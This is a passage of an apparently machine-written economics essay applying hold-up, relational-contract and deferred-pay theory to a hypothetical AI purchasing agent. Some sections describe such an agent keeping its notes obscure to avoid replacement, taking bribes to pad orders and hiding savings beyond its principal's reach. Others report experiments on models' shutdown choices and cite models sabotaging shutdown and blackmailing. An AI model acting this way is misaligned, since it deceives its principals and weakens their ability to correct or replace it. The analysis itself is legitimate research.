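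When the same partners deal with each other repeatedly, joint ownership can support cooperation better than sole ownership because both lose more if cooperation breaks down. Economists disagree about why. In a 2002 model by Halonen, partners who fall out keep dealing with each other, but uncooperatively. Joint ownership can then help patient partners cooperate because it is the worst arrangement for a single deal and so leaves both worse off after a breach.

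Blonski and Herbold assume instead that the partners separate. Neither can use a jointly owned asset until they agree on who gets it, and the haggling is expensive. In their example, once the wasteful option is available, partners who fall out but stay together lose 6 a period under sole ownership and only 3 under joint ownership, so by Halonen's logic sole ownership deters a breach better. Partners who separate lose 8 a period under either arrangement, so joint ownership deters a breach better only because it adds the one-off cost of haggling.

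For an AI agent, the haggling cost is attractive because it works like a forfeited stake that the manufacturer can't seize, since the money goes on lawyers and delay. But it deters a breach only if haggling is expensive. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, expects two parties with similar information to renegotiate cheaply as long as their rights are clear. Software agents might settle in seconds. An AI agent also can't legally co-own anything. The nearest equivalent to co-ownership would be a tool that runs only when both sides supply a key, but this wouldn't protect the agent if the manufacturer can copy the agent's key.

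Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a different way to "sell the firm" to an AI system, by rewarding it for the final results of the activity instead of for one narrow task. The purchasing agent might get a share of the manufacturer's profit instead of credits for each saving. If the manufacturer pays that share in credits, it can still withhold them after the agent has built the tool. If training has made the agent value the manufacturer's profit directly, the manufacturer has no payment to withhold, and the agent would build the tool anyway.

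### Fisher Body and General Motors

Economists still dispute whether the best-known example of hold-up actually happened. It concerns Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors (GM). According to *The holdup game* (2020), in 1934 William du Pont called a threat by the Fisher brothers to leave GM together "almost a hold up".

In 1919, GM agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. This protected Fisher's investment in new capacity, because GM could no longer threaten to buy elsewhere. It also left GM with a single supplier, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%. In the original account by Klein and colleagues, demand for closed cars then soared, and GM came to think the markup too generous. The markup had to cover the cost of capital, and each unit of capital was now producing far more bodies. Fisher also refused to put its plants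 next to GM's. GM found the relationship intolerable by 1924 and completed its takeover of Fisher in 1926.

Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article on why firms exist founded this field, went back to the records and concluded that no hold-up took place. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) reports that the body plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 stood near GM's. GM had owned 60% of Fisher Body since 1919, though for the first five years a voting trust prevented it from using those shares against the Fisher brothers' wishes. Several of the brothers sat on GM's executive committee by 1924, and Coase thought it ludicrous that they would have deliberately harmed the company.

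Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, accepted much of the evidence on location, counting 12 of the 14 assembly plants from 1919 to 1924 as close to GM's. In this reply, he dated the hold-up to 1925 and 1926, when Fisher refused to build a plant in Flint, Michigan. In 2009 he moved the date to 1922, arguing that Fisher used its reluctance to build beside GM to make GM pay half the cost of the new plants, while the 17.6% markup stayed the same. Coase saw nothing unusual in GM's contribution, since customers normally paid for equipment dedicated to them.

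Accounts of the Fisher Body case have given three different dates for the hold-up, so the case is weak evidence that hold-up is common. Other economists explain the merger without hold-up. Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) mentions collaborative learning and better coordination of production and inventories as explanations.

Coase and Klein agree that long-term contracts and the prospect of future business usually keep firms honest. One of Coase's examples was A. O. Smith, which made car frames mainly for GM on specialised equipment and stayed on good terms with it for decades without a merger. But Klein argues that an unexpected change in the market can make it profitable to break such arrangements. The purchasing agent and the manufacturer might both have been sincere when they agreed on terms, and then find after orders double that a threat would be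 more profitable than preserving the relationship.

### What coal contracts show

Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities, which is better evidence than one disputed merger. A utility that builds a power station beside a mine, or designs its boilers for one kind of coal, would find it expensive to switch. A long contract delays when one side can demand new terms, and Joskow found strong support for the prediction that buyers and sellers agree to longer contracts when such investments matter more.

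Causation could partly run the other way, since a utility that expects a long contract has more reason to build beside the mine. *Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker, 2016) reduced this problem by using the 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which affected how utilities bought coal. It compared changes over time between utilities that the amendment affected differently, and found wide support for the theory's prediction about what happens when specificity falls. The average coal contract shortened from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 years in the 1990s, according to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, though other changes in the industry may have contributed.

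Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, also largely confirmed the theory, except that contracts were shorter where mines had dedicated capacity to a buyer, rather than longer as the theory predicts. Contracts were also shorter between parties that had dealt with each other before, perhaps because that experience reduced the need for written protection.

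These studies show that firms seek protection when exposed to hold-up, but not that exposed firms behave more honestly. The protection also came from contracts that a court could enforce, which an AI agent can't get in its own name.

### What an agent builds, and who comes to depend on it

The purchasing agent pays for few of its specific investments itself. It learns about suppliers as a by-product of placing orders. The manufacturer rents the servers, and either it or the model's developer pays to tune the model to the firm. An agent that has invested nothing of its own has less to lose from hold-up than the owner of a printing press. If the manufacturer also paid the 6 units for the forecasting tool, the agent would have no reason to refuse to build it.

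But the manufacturer would then be the investor, and the same arithmetic would apply to it. If the tool is worth 10 with this agent and 2 with any other, an even split of the extra 8 leaves the manufacturer with 6, which is what it paid. The manufacturer can avoid this by insisting on a tool that any agent can operate.

Paying for computing time doesn't guarantee good work either. The manufacturer can't easily tell whether the agent's notes are thorough, or whether another agent could follow them. An agent that expects the manufacturer to copy its notes and replace it has a reason to keep them thin or obscure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a similar possibility: a future system that can resist changes to its goals might need "buying out" before it accepted a change, and might act beforehand to increase the compensation it could demand. They called this part of their analysis speculative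 in 2018. The concern also depends on the agent reasoning about its bargaining position, and an agent trained simply to document its work might keep good notes regardless.

They also draw on a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an agent gathers more information when its principal knows too little to overrule it. By that logic, the agent would have more reason to keep good notes if the manufacturer never read them, but the manufacturer would also find it harder to spot a padded order.

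The manufacturer's dependence on the agent tends to grow no matter who pays for the specialised assets. Suppliers, for example, may adapt their systems to the agent's way of ordering. In the earlier case, the agent's work was worth 16 a month and the manufacturer could net 4 with a replacement, so it would have paid up to 12 to avoid switching. If a year of dependence cuts that 4 to 2, the manufacturer would pay up to 14. An agent now earning 10 could ask for a large rise, and the best time to ask would be just before a production deadline.

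This dependence also makes cooperation easier to sustain. In the earlier calculation with a worse fallback of 2 for the manufacturer, both sides would keep their word at any pay between 11.33 and 12.89.

A cautious manufacturer will still want to protect itself, perhaps by keeping a second agent in training or requiring notes in a standard format. If these measures restore its fallback to 4, cooperation is again not self-enforcing at any rate of pay. They free the manufacturer from the agent's threats but also remove part of its own reason to keep its promises.

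The manufacturer can protect itself this way much more easily than the agent can. If the notes sit on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer can copy them in seconds and give them to a fresh copy of the same model. It then depends on whoever controls the model's weights and hardly at all on the agent that wrote the notes, whereas the agent can't copy the manufacturer.

The parties can partly choose how specific their assets are. Williamson points out that they can redesign a product to need fewer specific assets, with some loss of performance. The manufacturer could let the agent store general lessons about purchasing in a portable form while keeping supplier prices in a form that only the manufacturer's systems can read. Because the general lessons would be valuable elsewhere, the agent would have more reason to learn them well and would also have a better outside option.

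## Do worse alternatives make parties keep their word? Evidence from trade, experiments and AI agents

The theory predicts that the purchasing agent will have less reason to refuse a bribe if it can take general lessons about suppliers to a new principal. The coal studies can't test that prediction, because courts could enforce the contracts. A proper test needs parties that no court protects and whose alternatives vary for reasons unrelated to their trustworthiness.

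Good alternatives can weaken a party's promise by raising its outside option, *u*. They can also raise the one-time gain from breaking the promise, *g*, when someone else will pay more for what the party has promised. The manufacturer can lower *u* by making its agent's notes useless elsewhere, but this does not reduce the bribe a supplier might offer.

### Customers and farmers with few alternatives

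McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, surveyed 259 non-state manufacturers in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City in the mid-1990s. Although 91% of the managers said that the courts could not enforce a contract with a customer, customers paid an average of 38% of the bill after delivery. They could have kept the goods without paying the balance, but they paid mainly because they would want more goods later.

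McMillan and Woodruff measured a manufacturer's trust in a customer by the share of the bill paid after delivery, and compared this share across 224 relationships. It was 13 percentage points lower where the manufacturer's main competitor was within a kilometre, which made it easy for the customer to switch. Each additional maker of similar goods nearby was associated with a fall of just under one point, though this could be chance. In a smaller sample, customers who would have needed more than a week to find a new supplier were more likely to get credit, but the statistical support for this was also modest.

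Manufacturers with close competitors may differ from others in ways a single survey can't capture. The gap stayed between 11 and 16 points as McMillan and Woodruff added controls such as firm size and the credit the manufacturer itself received. But it came mostly from firms with 50 employees or fewer, where it was 19 points. Among larger firms it was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the number of similar manufacturers nearby mattered more for them. The measure also reflects how far manufacturers trusted their customers, not how the customers behaved.

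The customers' dependence had little to do with specialised assets. In three-quarters of the relationships, the manufacturer made the same product for other buyers. Customers stayed because finding another supplier was slow, which may hardly be an obstacle for AI agents. Hadfield and Koh expect searching to be easier for agents than for people, and a purchasing agent that can check every advertised job in a minute won't have that reason to stay.

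Contacts among firms made more difference than location did. When a manufacturer had first heard about a customer through other firms in its line of business, the customer paid 20 percentage points more of the bill after delivery. Manufacturers who talked at least monthly to a customer's other suppliers let the customer pay 19 points more after delivery. These effects lasted as relationships aged, which McMillan and Woodruff took as a sign that firms were jointly punishing defaulters. If the networks had only provided information about new customers, their effects would have faded as the manufacturer got to know the customer.

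Joint punishment has an advantage over confinement because it lowers only a cheat's outside option. Other suppliers refuse a customer that has defaulted, but they still sell to one that paid its bills before leaving. Confining an agent by making its notes unreadable to competitors lowers an honest agent's outside option as much as a dishonest one's. But a blacklist works only if outsiders can recognise a breach. Malcomson doubted that they often could, and a padded order is harder to recognise than an unpaid bill.

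Rwanda's coffee industry offers a stronger test, because geography affects how many alternatives each farmer has. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020), in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, studied the mills that process coffee cherries and the smallholders who supply them. A mill may lend a farmer money before the harvest. During the harvest, the farmer may hand over cherries for a "second payment" that comes weeks later, and afterwards the mill may help with school fees. No court enforces these arrangements, so the farmer can take the loan and sell to another mill, and the mill can take the cherries and never make the second payment.

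The researchers surveyed nearly all of the country's 214 mills in 2012, along with five randomly chosen farmers for each, and combined the answers into an index of how much the two sides relied on such promises. Simply comparing mills with many and few competitors could mislead, because new mills might choose to open next to badly run ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria therefore used an engineering model that scores land for its suitability as a mill site, based on features such as springs and roads. They compared mills that had equally suitable land within 5 kilometres but different amounts of suitable land between 5 and 10 kilometres away. The suitable land in this outer ring affects how many competitors a mill has, but in a later survey it was not linked to farmers' other earnings or access to bank accounts.

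One extra mill within 10 kilometres lowered the index by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 in the simple comparison. It also cut farmers' revenue by about 8%, even though it gave them an alternative buyer. Without a second payment they could trust, farmers had no good way to save for the months after the harvest, so they processed more of their coffee at home and sold it when they needed cash. Home-processed coffee brought the equivalent of about 140 Rwandan francs per kilogram of cherries, compared with 200 from a mill.

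This is good evidence that a party can benefit from having fewer alternatives. A farmer who can't easily sell elsewhere can credibly promise to deliver, and so gets the loan. By the same logic, the manufacturer might trust its purchasing agent with a much larger budget if the agent couldn't easily leave, and the agent might gain more from the larger budget than it lost by having fewer alternatives.

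The farmers' temptation explains only part of the fall. Trust also weakened where the extra competitors were out of the farmer's reach, apparently because they took business from the farmer's mill and left it with less future profit to protect. The average mill already had six competitors, and an extra one did less damage where there were fewer than four, so the results don't support leaving an agent with no alternatives. The mills were not especially reliable either, since a third of the farmers who reported second payments in a 2019 survey had known a mill to default on one.

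### When the price elsewhere jumps

A sudden rise in the market price increases the one-time gain from breaking a promise but leaves long-run alternatives much as they were. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, traced the effect in four years of customs records on Kenyan roses. Exporters sell some of their roses at auctions in the Netherlands, where prices rise sharply before Valentine's Day, and others directly to foreign wholesalers at prices that mostly stay the same all year. Courts can do little to enforce direct sales, because a wholesaler can always claim that the roses arrived in bad condition.

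An exporter that keeps supplying a wholesaler when auction prices peak gives up the extra money it could make at auction, so the relationship must be worth at least that much to it. *The value of international business relationships*, published by Microeconomic Insights, describes a relationship as "only as valuable as the largest temptation it can resist". Across 189 relationships, the average one was worth at least 384% of its average weekly revenue to the two sides together, and at least 161% to the exporter alone.

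If the two sides are already trading as much as their trust in each other allows, an unexpected 10% rise in the auction price should make them cut the volume by 10%, which keeps the temptation constant. Macchiavello and Morjaria estimated a cut of 9.4% over three seasons, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 17%. Relationships did not end more often in weeks when auction prices were high, and the traders seem to have limited the temptation in advance by committing fewer roses. The price that wholesalers paid did not clearly respond, which fits the joint condition, since that condition does not depend on the price they pay.

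The manufacturer could copy this by capping the orders its agent can place when prices are volatile. A supplier would then have less to gain from a padded order and would offer a smaller bribe, while the agent's outside option would stay the same.

Evidence from Kenya's flower trade fits the theory less well. In January 2008, post-election violence kept workers away from many flower farms. Exporters in the affected regions were missing half their workforce on average and had to choose which wholesalers to serve. Deliveries held up best in relationships of middling age and less well in both the newest and the oldest, even though relationships had grown more valuable with each season of deliveries and exporters had most to lose in the oldest ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria argue that a long-standing exporter had already proved itself reliable, so a missed delivery would not drive the wholesaler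 away. On that account, a valuable relationship keeps a party diligent only while a lapse would put the relationship at risk.

Coffee mills that sell abroad sometimes break their promises when prices rise. Blouin and Macchiavello (2019), in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, examined 967 loans to 272 mills in 24 countries. Each loan was backed by a mill's contract to deliver coffee later to a foreign buyer. Some contracts fixed the price, while others let it follow the world market. When the world price rose by 10% more than futures prices had implied, the default rate rose by almost 3 percentage points under fixed-price contracts but did not rise under market-linked ones.

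Higher world prices might also have raised the mills' costs and left them unable to deliver. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at price jumps after the harvest, when the mills had already paid their farmers. Fixed-price deliveries due in the week after a jump were about 12 percentage points more likely to end in default than those due in the week before. Combining the two methods, they estimated that the mill could have delivered but chose not to in 42% to 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts.

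A mill that defaulted was less likely to get another loan from the same lender, especially if the default followed a price rise, when a deliberate breach was more likely. But the penalty was bearable, since almost all the defaulting mills were still in business years later. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that, for the median contract, staying on good terms with the buyer and the lender was worth 44% of the contract's value.

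Linking the price to the market removed the extra temptation without reducing anyone's alternatives, but the mill had to bear the risk of a price fall. The manufacturer could likewise promise to match what its agent could actually earn elsewhere, so the agent would have no reason to leave for better pay. That promise would not deter bribery, because no market rate sets the size of a bribe.

### When competition brings more trust

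Some studies of trade credit suggest the opposite of the Vietnamese survey. In their Rwandan paper, Macchiavello and Morjaria cite work by Fisman and Raturi in five African countries, where suppliers with monopoly power gave less credit. They also cite Ghani and Reed, whose evidence from Sierra Leone suggests that sellers competed by extending credit after a new ice manufacturer entered the market. In an experiment by Casaburi and Reed, traders randomly offered higher resale prices lent more to farmers.

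Macchiavello and Morjaria's explanation is that in trade credit usually only the customer can cheat, so suppliers are free to compete for customers by trusting them more, whereas in Rwanda either side could cheat. Another possible reason is that a monopolist that takes nearly all the gains from trade can't safely offer credit, because its customer has little to lose by defaulting. The pay cut undid the purchasing agent's honesty in a similar way.

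An AI agent's relationship with its principal looks more like the Rwandan case than the ice trade. The agent can pad orders and the manufacturer can wipe credits, so a competitor's arrival could make both less likely to keep their promises.

### Scarce jobs and scarce workers in the laboratory

An experimenter can change the number of alternatives while holding everything else fixed, which field studies can't do. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, set up a market in which nobody enforced agreements. Most trades began with a private offer to a particular partner instead of an open offer to everyone. Partners punished poor work by ending the relationship, which strongly affected performance. In lasting relationships, effort was high and the partners shared the gains generously.

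*Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2008) tested whether the threat of ending a relationship still worked in a market with more jobs than workers. Informal agreements to work hard still emerged, and firms sustained them by paying higher wages to workers who performed. Long-term relationships were less common than when jobs were scarce, according to the abstract of the published version.

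Both results fit the agent's condition, but they are harder to reconcile with Shapiro and Stiglitz's result that no wage is high enough when an equally good job is waiting. One possible explanation is that the next job wasn't equally good. A firm pays a premium to workers who have already performed well for it, so a worker who changes firms presumably has to earn the premium again. The relationship itself then makes leaving costly, even though nobody is preventing the worker from leaving.

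That could happen with an AI agent too, if the manufacturer gradually gave it larger budgets and more freedom as it proved reliable. But people may also repay generous wages with effort out of fairness, and experiments on people don't show whether a language model would do the same.

### Language models with something to lose

All of this evidence concerns people and firms, who are worse off when they lose income. It doesn't show whether a language model responds to payments and penalties in the same way. In a 2025 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. Some versions of the offer included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. According to Transformer, the model accepted a deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated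 the money. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, and a gift to charity differs from the loss of a balance that the model has earned. The result is still a reason not to assume that money will influence a model just because a principal can offer it.

In October 2026, Perrault and Wilder published a much closer test in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They put three recent models in a simulated world where the models had to pay for their own computing. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Each model had a balance of credits, and upkeep cost 10 credits a round. If the balance fell below zero, the instance would shut down for good and lose its context, meaning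 everything in its working memory. Perrault and Wilder told each model in the prompt that a credit was worth about one dollar and that it could later spend credits on its own goals.

The researchers then offered pairs of options that set the model's interests against another model's. In one pair, the model had 9 credits, one too few to pay for the round. It could take a task paying 1 credit, end the round on zero and survive, or it could earn nothing and shut down, which would give the other model 10,000 credits. A second pair reversed the positions, and the model could earn 100 credits by letting the other one shut down. Further pairs traded credits between the two models or changed which kinds of task each would do.

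Perrault and Wilder varied the description of the other model, from an exact copy to a stranger that spent its spare credits on video games. They also varied the setting. In the basic version, the other model would never learn of the choice. In a second, future partners could see the choice. In a third, the prompt told the model that it was in an evaluation used for training, which would score it on its average credits over many runs.

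All three models preferred more credits to fewer when nothing else was at stake, but they differed in what they would give up. Fable 5.1 generally valued other models' credits as highly as its own and accepted shutdown to benefit nearly any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted shutdown if the prompt called the other model its "continuation", and almost never otherwise. Calling it a "fork" instead reversed that choice, although both prompts described an instance with the same weights and context.

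How much an agent loses by forfeiting a stake therefore depends on what it counts as itself. Suppose the manufacturer threatens to shut down its purchasing agent if the agent takes a bribe, but a copy with the same memory will carry on and keep the proceeds. An agent that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol might or might not treat the shutdown as a loss, depending on how somebody had described the copy. The *F* in the agent's condition could be large or close to zero even if the facts stayed the same.

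Reputation also affected the models differently. When future partners could see their choices, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave other models more credits and more of the tasks they preferred. But this did not make GPT-5.6 Sol more willing to accept its own shutdown or less willing to let another model shut down. Visibility made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose cooperation Perrault and Wilder attribute mostly to something other than expected rewards.

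An agent like Fable 5.1 may still need confinement even though it cooperates with nothing at stake, because generosity towards other models isn't loyalty to a principal. The supplier that wants a padded order may be using an AI agent too, and the experiment gives no reason to expect a model so considerate of other models to refuse that agent's request.

The models were most self-interested when the prompt described credits as their score. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 then became much less willing to give anything up for others, and Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies over strangers. Losing a balance should deter a model most under these conditions, but a principal that has its agent trained to care about credits might not make it more honest. If the supplier can also pay its bribe in credits, an agent that cares twice as much about them has twice as much to lose and to gain, so the condition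 for honesty is no easier to meet. Any reason for honesty unrelated to credits would also count for relatively less.

The experiment is limited as evidence about exit. No model could leave for another principal. Every prompt presented the first round, and the model made only one choice, so it had no relationship to protect. The credits bought nothing. Some models also seemed to suspect a test: GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation might be artificial in 19% of its basic responses, and Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. The results bear on whether models treat credits and shutdown as losses, as the theory assumes, but not on whether a model keeps its word for longer when its alternatives are worse.

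### Whether an agent's preferences stay the same

The calculations for the purchasing agent also assume that it will value the same things next month. People's wants change too, but a coffee mill's owners can be expected to prefer a higher price every year. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, like the agents in economics textbooks. The models may have done so partly because they were trained on such textbooks. Hadfield and Koh also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who challenge the idea that the models have stable preferences.

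Hadfield and Koh report 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. In 2026, Fable 5.1 gave up its own instance for the sake of strangers. The models and settings were different, so this doesn't show that any one system's behavior changed. But a manufacturer that had used the earlier results to predict how Fable 5.1 would respond to a threat of shutdown would have been badly wrong.

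Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' dispositions aren't very "sticky", and a different framing or role can change their behaviour dramatically. They expect dispositions to become more stable. Developers who want agents to work as something like permanent employees have good reason to train them to hold more durable attitudes towards themselves and others, because an agent that anyone can talk into a new role is a poor negotiator. As agents' attitudes become more durable, the evidence from the rose and coffee trades should become a better guide to their behaviour, provided they durably care about something a principal can withhold.

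AI agents may care about things other than money. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up some credits to do routine data labelling instead of tutoring, and Fable 5.1 preferred a varied mix of tasks. A manufacturer could test its own agent the same way, by offering it choices between credits, kinds of work and future access, then rewording the choices to see whether its answers stay the same. Asking the agent for its reasons would be less reliable, because in several of the comparisons GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour changed but the summaries of its reasoning barely mentioned why.

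## Keeping an agent's earnings inside the relationship

Losing a balance of credits hurts an agent less if it has savings somewhere else. Economists worked out how much less while studying why poor countries repay foreign loans. Creditors can seldom use a court to collect from such a country, or from the purchasing agent. The usual explanation in the 1980s was that countries repay to protect their reputations, because nobody would lend to a defaulter again.

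Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, proved that this threat can't support any lending if the country is free to save abroad, even if a country that defaults once never gets another loan. Their proof assumes that anyone with cash can buy a prepaid contract, where the buyer pays now and receives an agreed amount later, which can be larger if the harvest fails. The seller doesn't have to trust the buyer, because the buyer never owes anything.

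The proof starts when the ratio of the country's debt to the value of its future income is at its highest level, *k*. The country stops repaying and spends the money on prepaid contracts instead. Each year, these contracts pay the gap between *k* times the value of its remaining income and the debt it would still have owed. That debt never exceeds *k* times the value of the remaining income, so the gap is never negative and the country never has to pay anything after buying the contracts. Investors can therefore safely sell them at the ordinary market price.

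The country now has all the protection that the loans gave it, and it pays less. Each year it is better off by *k* times that year's income than if it had honoured the debt. It therefore has a reason to default unless *k* is zero, which means no debt, and lenders who foresee this don't lend.

The purchasing agent could borrow from the manufacturer in the same way. Suppose its own projects need 10 extra units of computing time every second month. The manufacturer advances the 10 units, and the agent repays 11 a month later out of its earnings. If a cloud company offers the same 10% a month for early payment, the agent could instead keep the 11 just before repaying, when its debt is largest, and pay the cloud company 9.09 for computing time worth 10 next month. The agent would get its 10 units on schedule with 1.91 to spare, and could repeat this every two months without borrowing again. It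 needs only earnings that the manufacturer can't reach and a seller that will accept them as payment.

The earlier condition for honest work still holds, but fewer of the benefits the agent would give up count as a loss. The purchasing agent earns 2 a month more with the manufacturer than it could elsewhere. Savings can't replace that premium if the agent earns it by knowing the manufacturer's suppliers. But if the premium consists of advances in lean months, the agent could cover those months from savings, and a bribe of 30 would give it enough to do so.

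Lenders can sometimes punish a defaulter directly, for example by seizing its foreign assets or obstructing its trade. In a second theorem, Bulow and Rogoff show that a country can then borrow up to the present value of those penalties, and that a good repayment record does not raise that limit. If the old lender has a real advantage over new ones, reputation can support some debt, but no more than the country's cost of switching lenders. They thought this cost was small for most countries. It may be larger for an agent that has spent a year learning one firm's suppliers.

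Bulow and Rogoff also cite historical research by Barry Eichengreen and by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton, in which a country's access to credit seemed to depend on its trade and national income but not on whether it had repaid in the past.

### When a breach costs more than one relationship

Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, find that the theorem depends on the country having only one debt relationship and being able to earn the market return on savings abroad regardless of its past behavior.

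An AI agent may not be able to save as safely as the country in Bulow and Rogoff's model, where courts in the investors' own countries make them honour prepaid contracts. A cloud company that took the agent's 9.09 and delivered nothing would face no lawsuit from the agent. Kehoe and Cole (1994) show in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt* that the power of reputation depends critically on whether bankers can default on what they owe to governments. If outsiders can cheat the agent freely, a principal that reliably pays is worth more to it, and the threat of losing that principal regains some force. The agent can partly avoid the problem by hoarding digital tokens under a key it controls, much as a country can stockpile gold, but it still has to find an honest seller when it wants to spend them.

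The other condition fails if one breach damages many relationships. Kehoe and Cole (1997) argue in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* that a country that can save benefits only temporarily from good relations with its bankers. But if it defaults, it may also lose the trust of partners outside banking, where the benefits last, and this spillover in reputation can support a large amount of borrowing. Suppose the purchasing agent also works for a second firm on the same terms, and that firm would drop it for cheating the manufacturer. The agent would then lose 36 instead of 18 by cheating, which is more than the bribe of 30 even without a stake.

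Bulow and Rogoff had allowed for this, writing that if a default set off a trade war, the cost of that war would limit how much the country could borrow. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the wider damage. For an agent, the damage depends on whether other principals hear of the breach and recognise it as a breach. If one copy of a model takes a bribe, other copies might also lose work, but the copy that took the bribe may not regard their loss as its own.

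Bulow and Rogoff concluded that reputation could support debt if a country could not hold assets abroad, an assumption they thought unrealistic. A principal can come much closer to meeting that condition with an agent by deferring payment or by paying in something worth little elsewhere.

### Deferred pay

The economist Edward Lazear argued in 1979 that firms may prefer pay that rises steeply with age even when productivity does not. Young workers accept pay below the value of their output in exchange for pay above it later, and a worker caught shirking loses that later pay. The arrangement suits jobs in which the employer can't easily monitor workers.

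Suppose the manufacturer still owes its purchasing agent 10 a month but holds back 4 of each payment for three months. The withheld balance reaches 12 after the third payment and stays there, because the manufacturer then releases 4 each month as it withholds another 4. This balance equals the gap between the bribe of 30 and the agent's future loss of 18. The example leaves aside the manufacturer's own temptation to keep the money.

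The 12 withheld credits count in full only if the agent values later pay as much as immediate pay. If they earn no interest, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is no more honest than before. After the third month it receives 10 a month, 6 from the current month and 4 from an earlier one, so leaving would still cost it 2 a month, with a present value of 18. It would forfeit the 12 credits, but part of its future pay would no longer be withheld.

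The manufacturer could solve this by paying interest on the balance, but to make up for the delay it would have to pay about 11% a month, or 1.33. Its total monthly bill would then be 11.33, the same flat rate that would have kept the agent honest without deferral. The manufacturer would be ahead only by the 12 it withheld at the start.

A cheaper solution works if the agent discounts the future only because the project might close. The manufacturer can promise to pay out the whole balance on closure. The balance then keeps its full value without interest, because the agent gets its 12 whatever happens to the project, so long as it stays and doesn't cheat.

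Deferred pay is a weak deterrent in the early months, when little has been withheld. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) treats withheld wages as a fund that the worker forfeits if caught shirking. A worker whose career pay only matches what other jobs offer will shirk until the fund outweighs the gain from shirking. The purchasing agent also has some future income to lose, so it would refuse any bribe up to 18 in its first month, 22 in its second and 26 in its third. If the manufacturer caught only half of all padded orders, a bribe of 30 would be as tempting as one of 60. The withheld balance would then have to reach 42 before the agent would refuse the bribe, which would take more than ten months at 4 a month.

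The employer can fill the fund itself on the first day. Akerlof and Katz find that this is the cheapest solution in their basic model, where workers can't post a bond and employers never dismiss anyone unfairly. The worker collects the money at retirement, so over a career the firm pays the full amount of the fund on top of what the market requires. They also suggest starting new workers on tasks that are easy to check. The manufacturer could similarly limit the agent to small orders until the balance has built up.

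### After the last payment

Deferred pay deters less as the last payment approaches. If both sides know that December is the last month, the agent risks losing only the balance of 12 by taking the bribe of 30. The manufacturer would need to let the balance grow to 30 by then and hold it until after checking the December orders. If it paid everything out on the last working day, an agent that had padded an order that morning would lose nothing.

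*Deferred Compensation and Gift Exchange* (Huck, Seltzer and Wallace, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment that used the same structure on a small scale, with people playing firms and workers over three periods. A purely self-interested worker should work unpaid in the first period, in the hope of later wages, and collect those wages in the third without working. Workers chose the effort that served them best, given the wages on offer, in about 70% of cases, and they responded strongly to future pay. Firms that were at first reluctant to defer pay learned to do it. Workers also put in extra effort when a person offered them unusually high wages, but not when a computer made a similar offer.

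Employees who leave before their stock options vest, typically after about three years, forfeit them. Once the options vest, employees own them outright, so the stake they would lose by leaving disappears all at once. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, found that annual departures were lower by about 2% of the workforce in the three years after a large grant to a broad range of staff. The drop appeared only when the stock market had risen since the grant, giving employees something to forfeit, which suggests that the options caused it. In the fourth year, 87% of the reduction reversed.

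*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) used individual employee records and nearly random vesting dates. Shortly after vesting, option owners became 88% to 239% more likely to quit. The options had delayed departures by three to five months.

A single grant therefore mostly delays the agent's departure. The manufacturer's rolling schedule avoids the sudden drop because some pay is always waiting, but the manufacturer has to keep adding to the balance for as long as it wants to discourage the agent from leaving. Vesting also penalises every departure, honest or not. A manufacturer worried only about padded orders could pay the balance to an agent that left after its orders had passed inspection. This would still punish cheating without weakening the agent's outside option.

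The form of the balance also matters. Aldatmaz and colleagues point out that unvested options are worth most when share prices are high, which tends to be when other firms are hiring. A balance fixed in money doesn't rise in value this way. If the manufacturer instead owed the agent hours of computing time, the balance would gain value when computing became scarce, which may also be when competitors are bidding hardest for agents.

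Lazear's arrangement also required firms to set a fixed retirement age, because workers who earn more than they produce late in their careers don't want to retire. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, David Balan argues that firms made fewer such agreements with young workers, or none, after the law banned mandatory retirement. Nothing comparable prevents a manufacturer from retiring an agent. That makes deferral easier for the manufacturer to offer and riskier for the agent to accept.

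### Credits that work only inside

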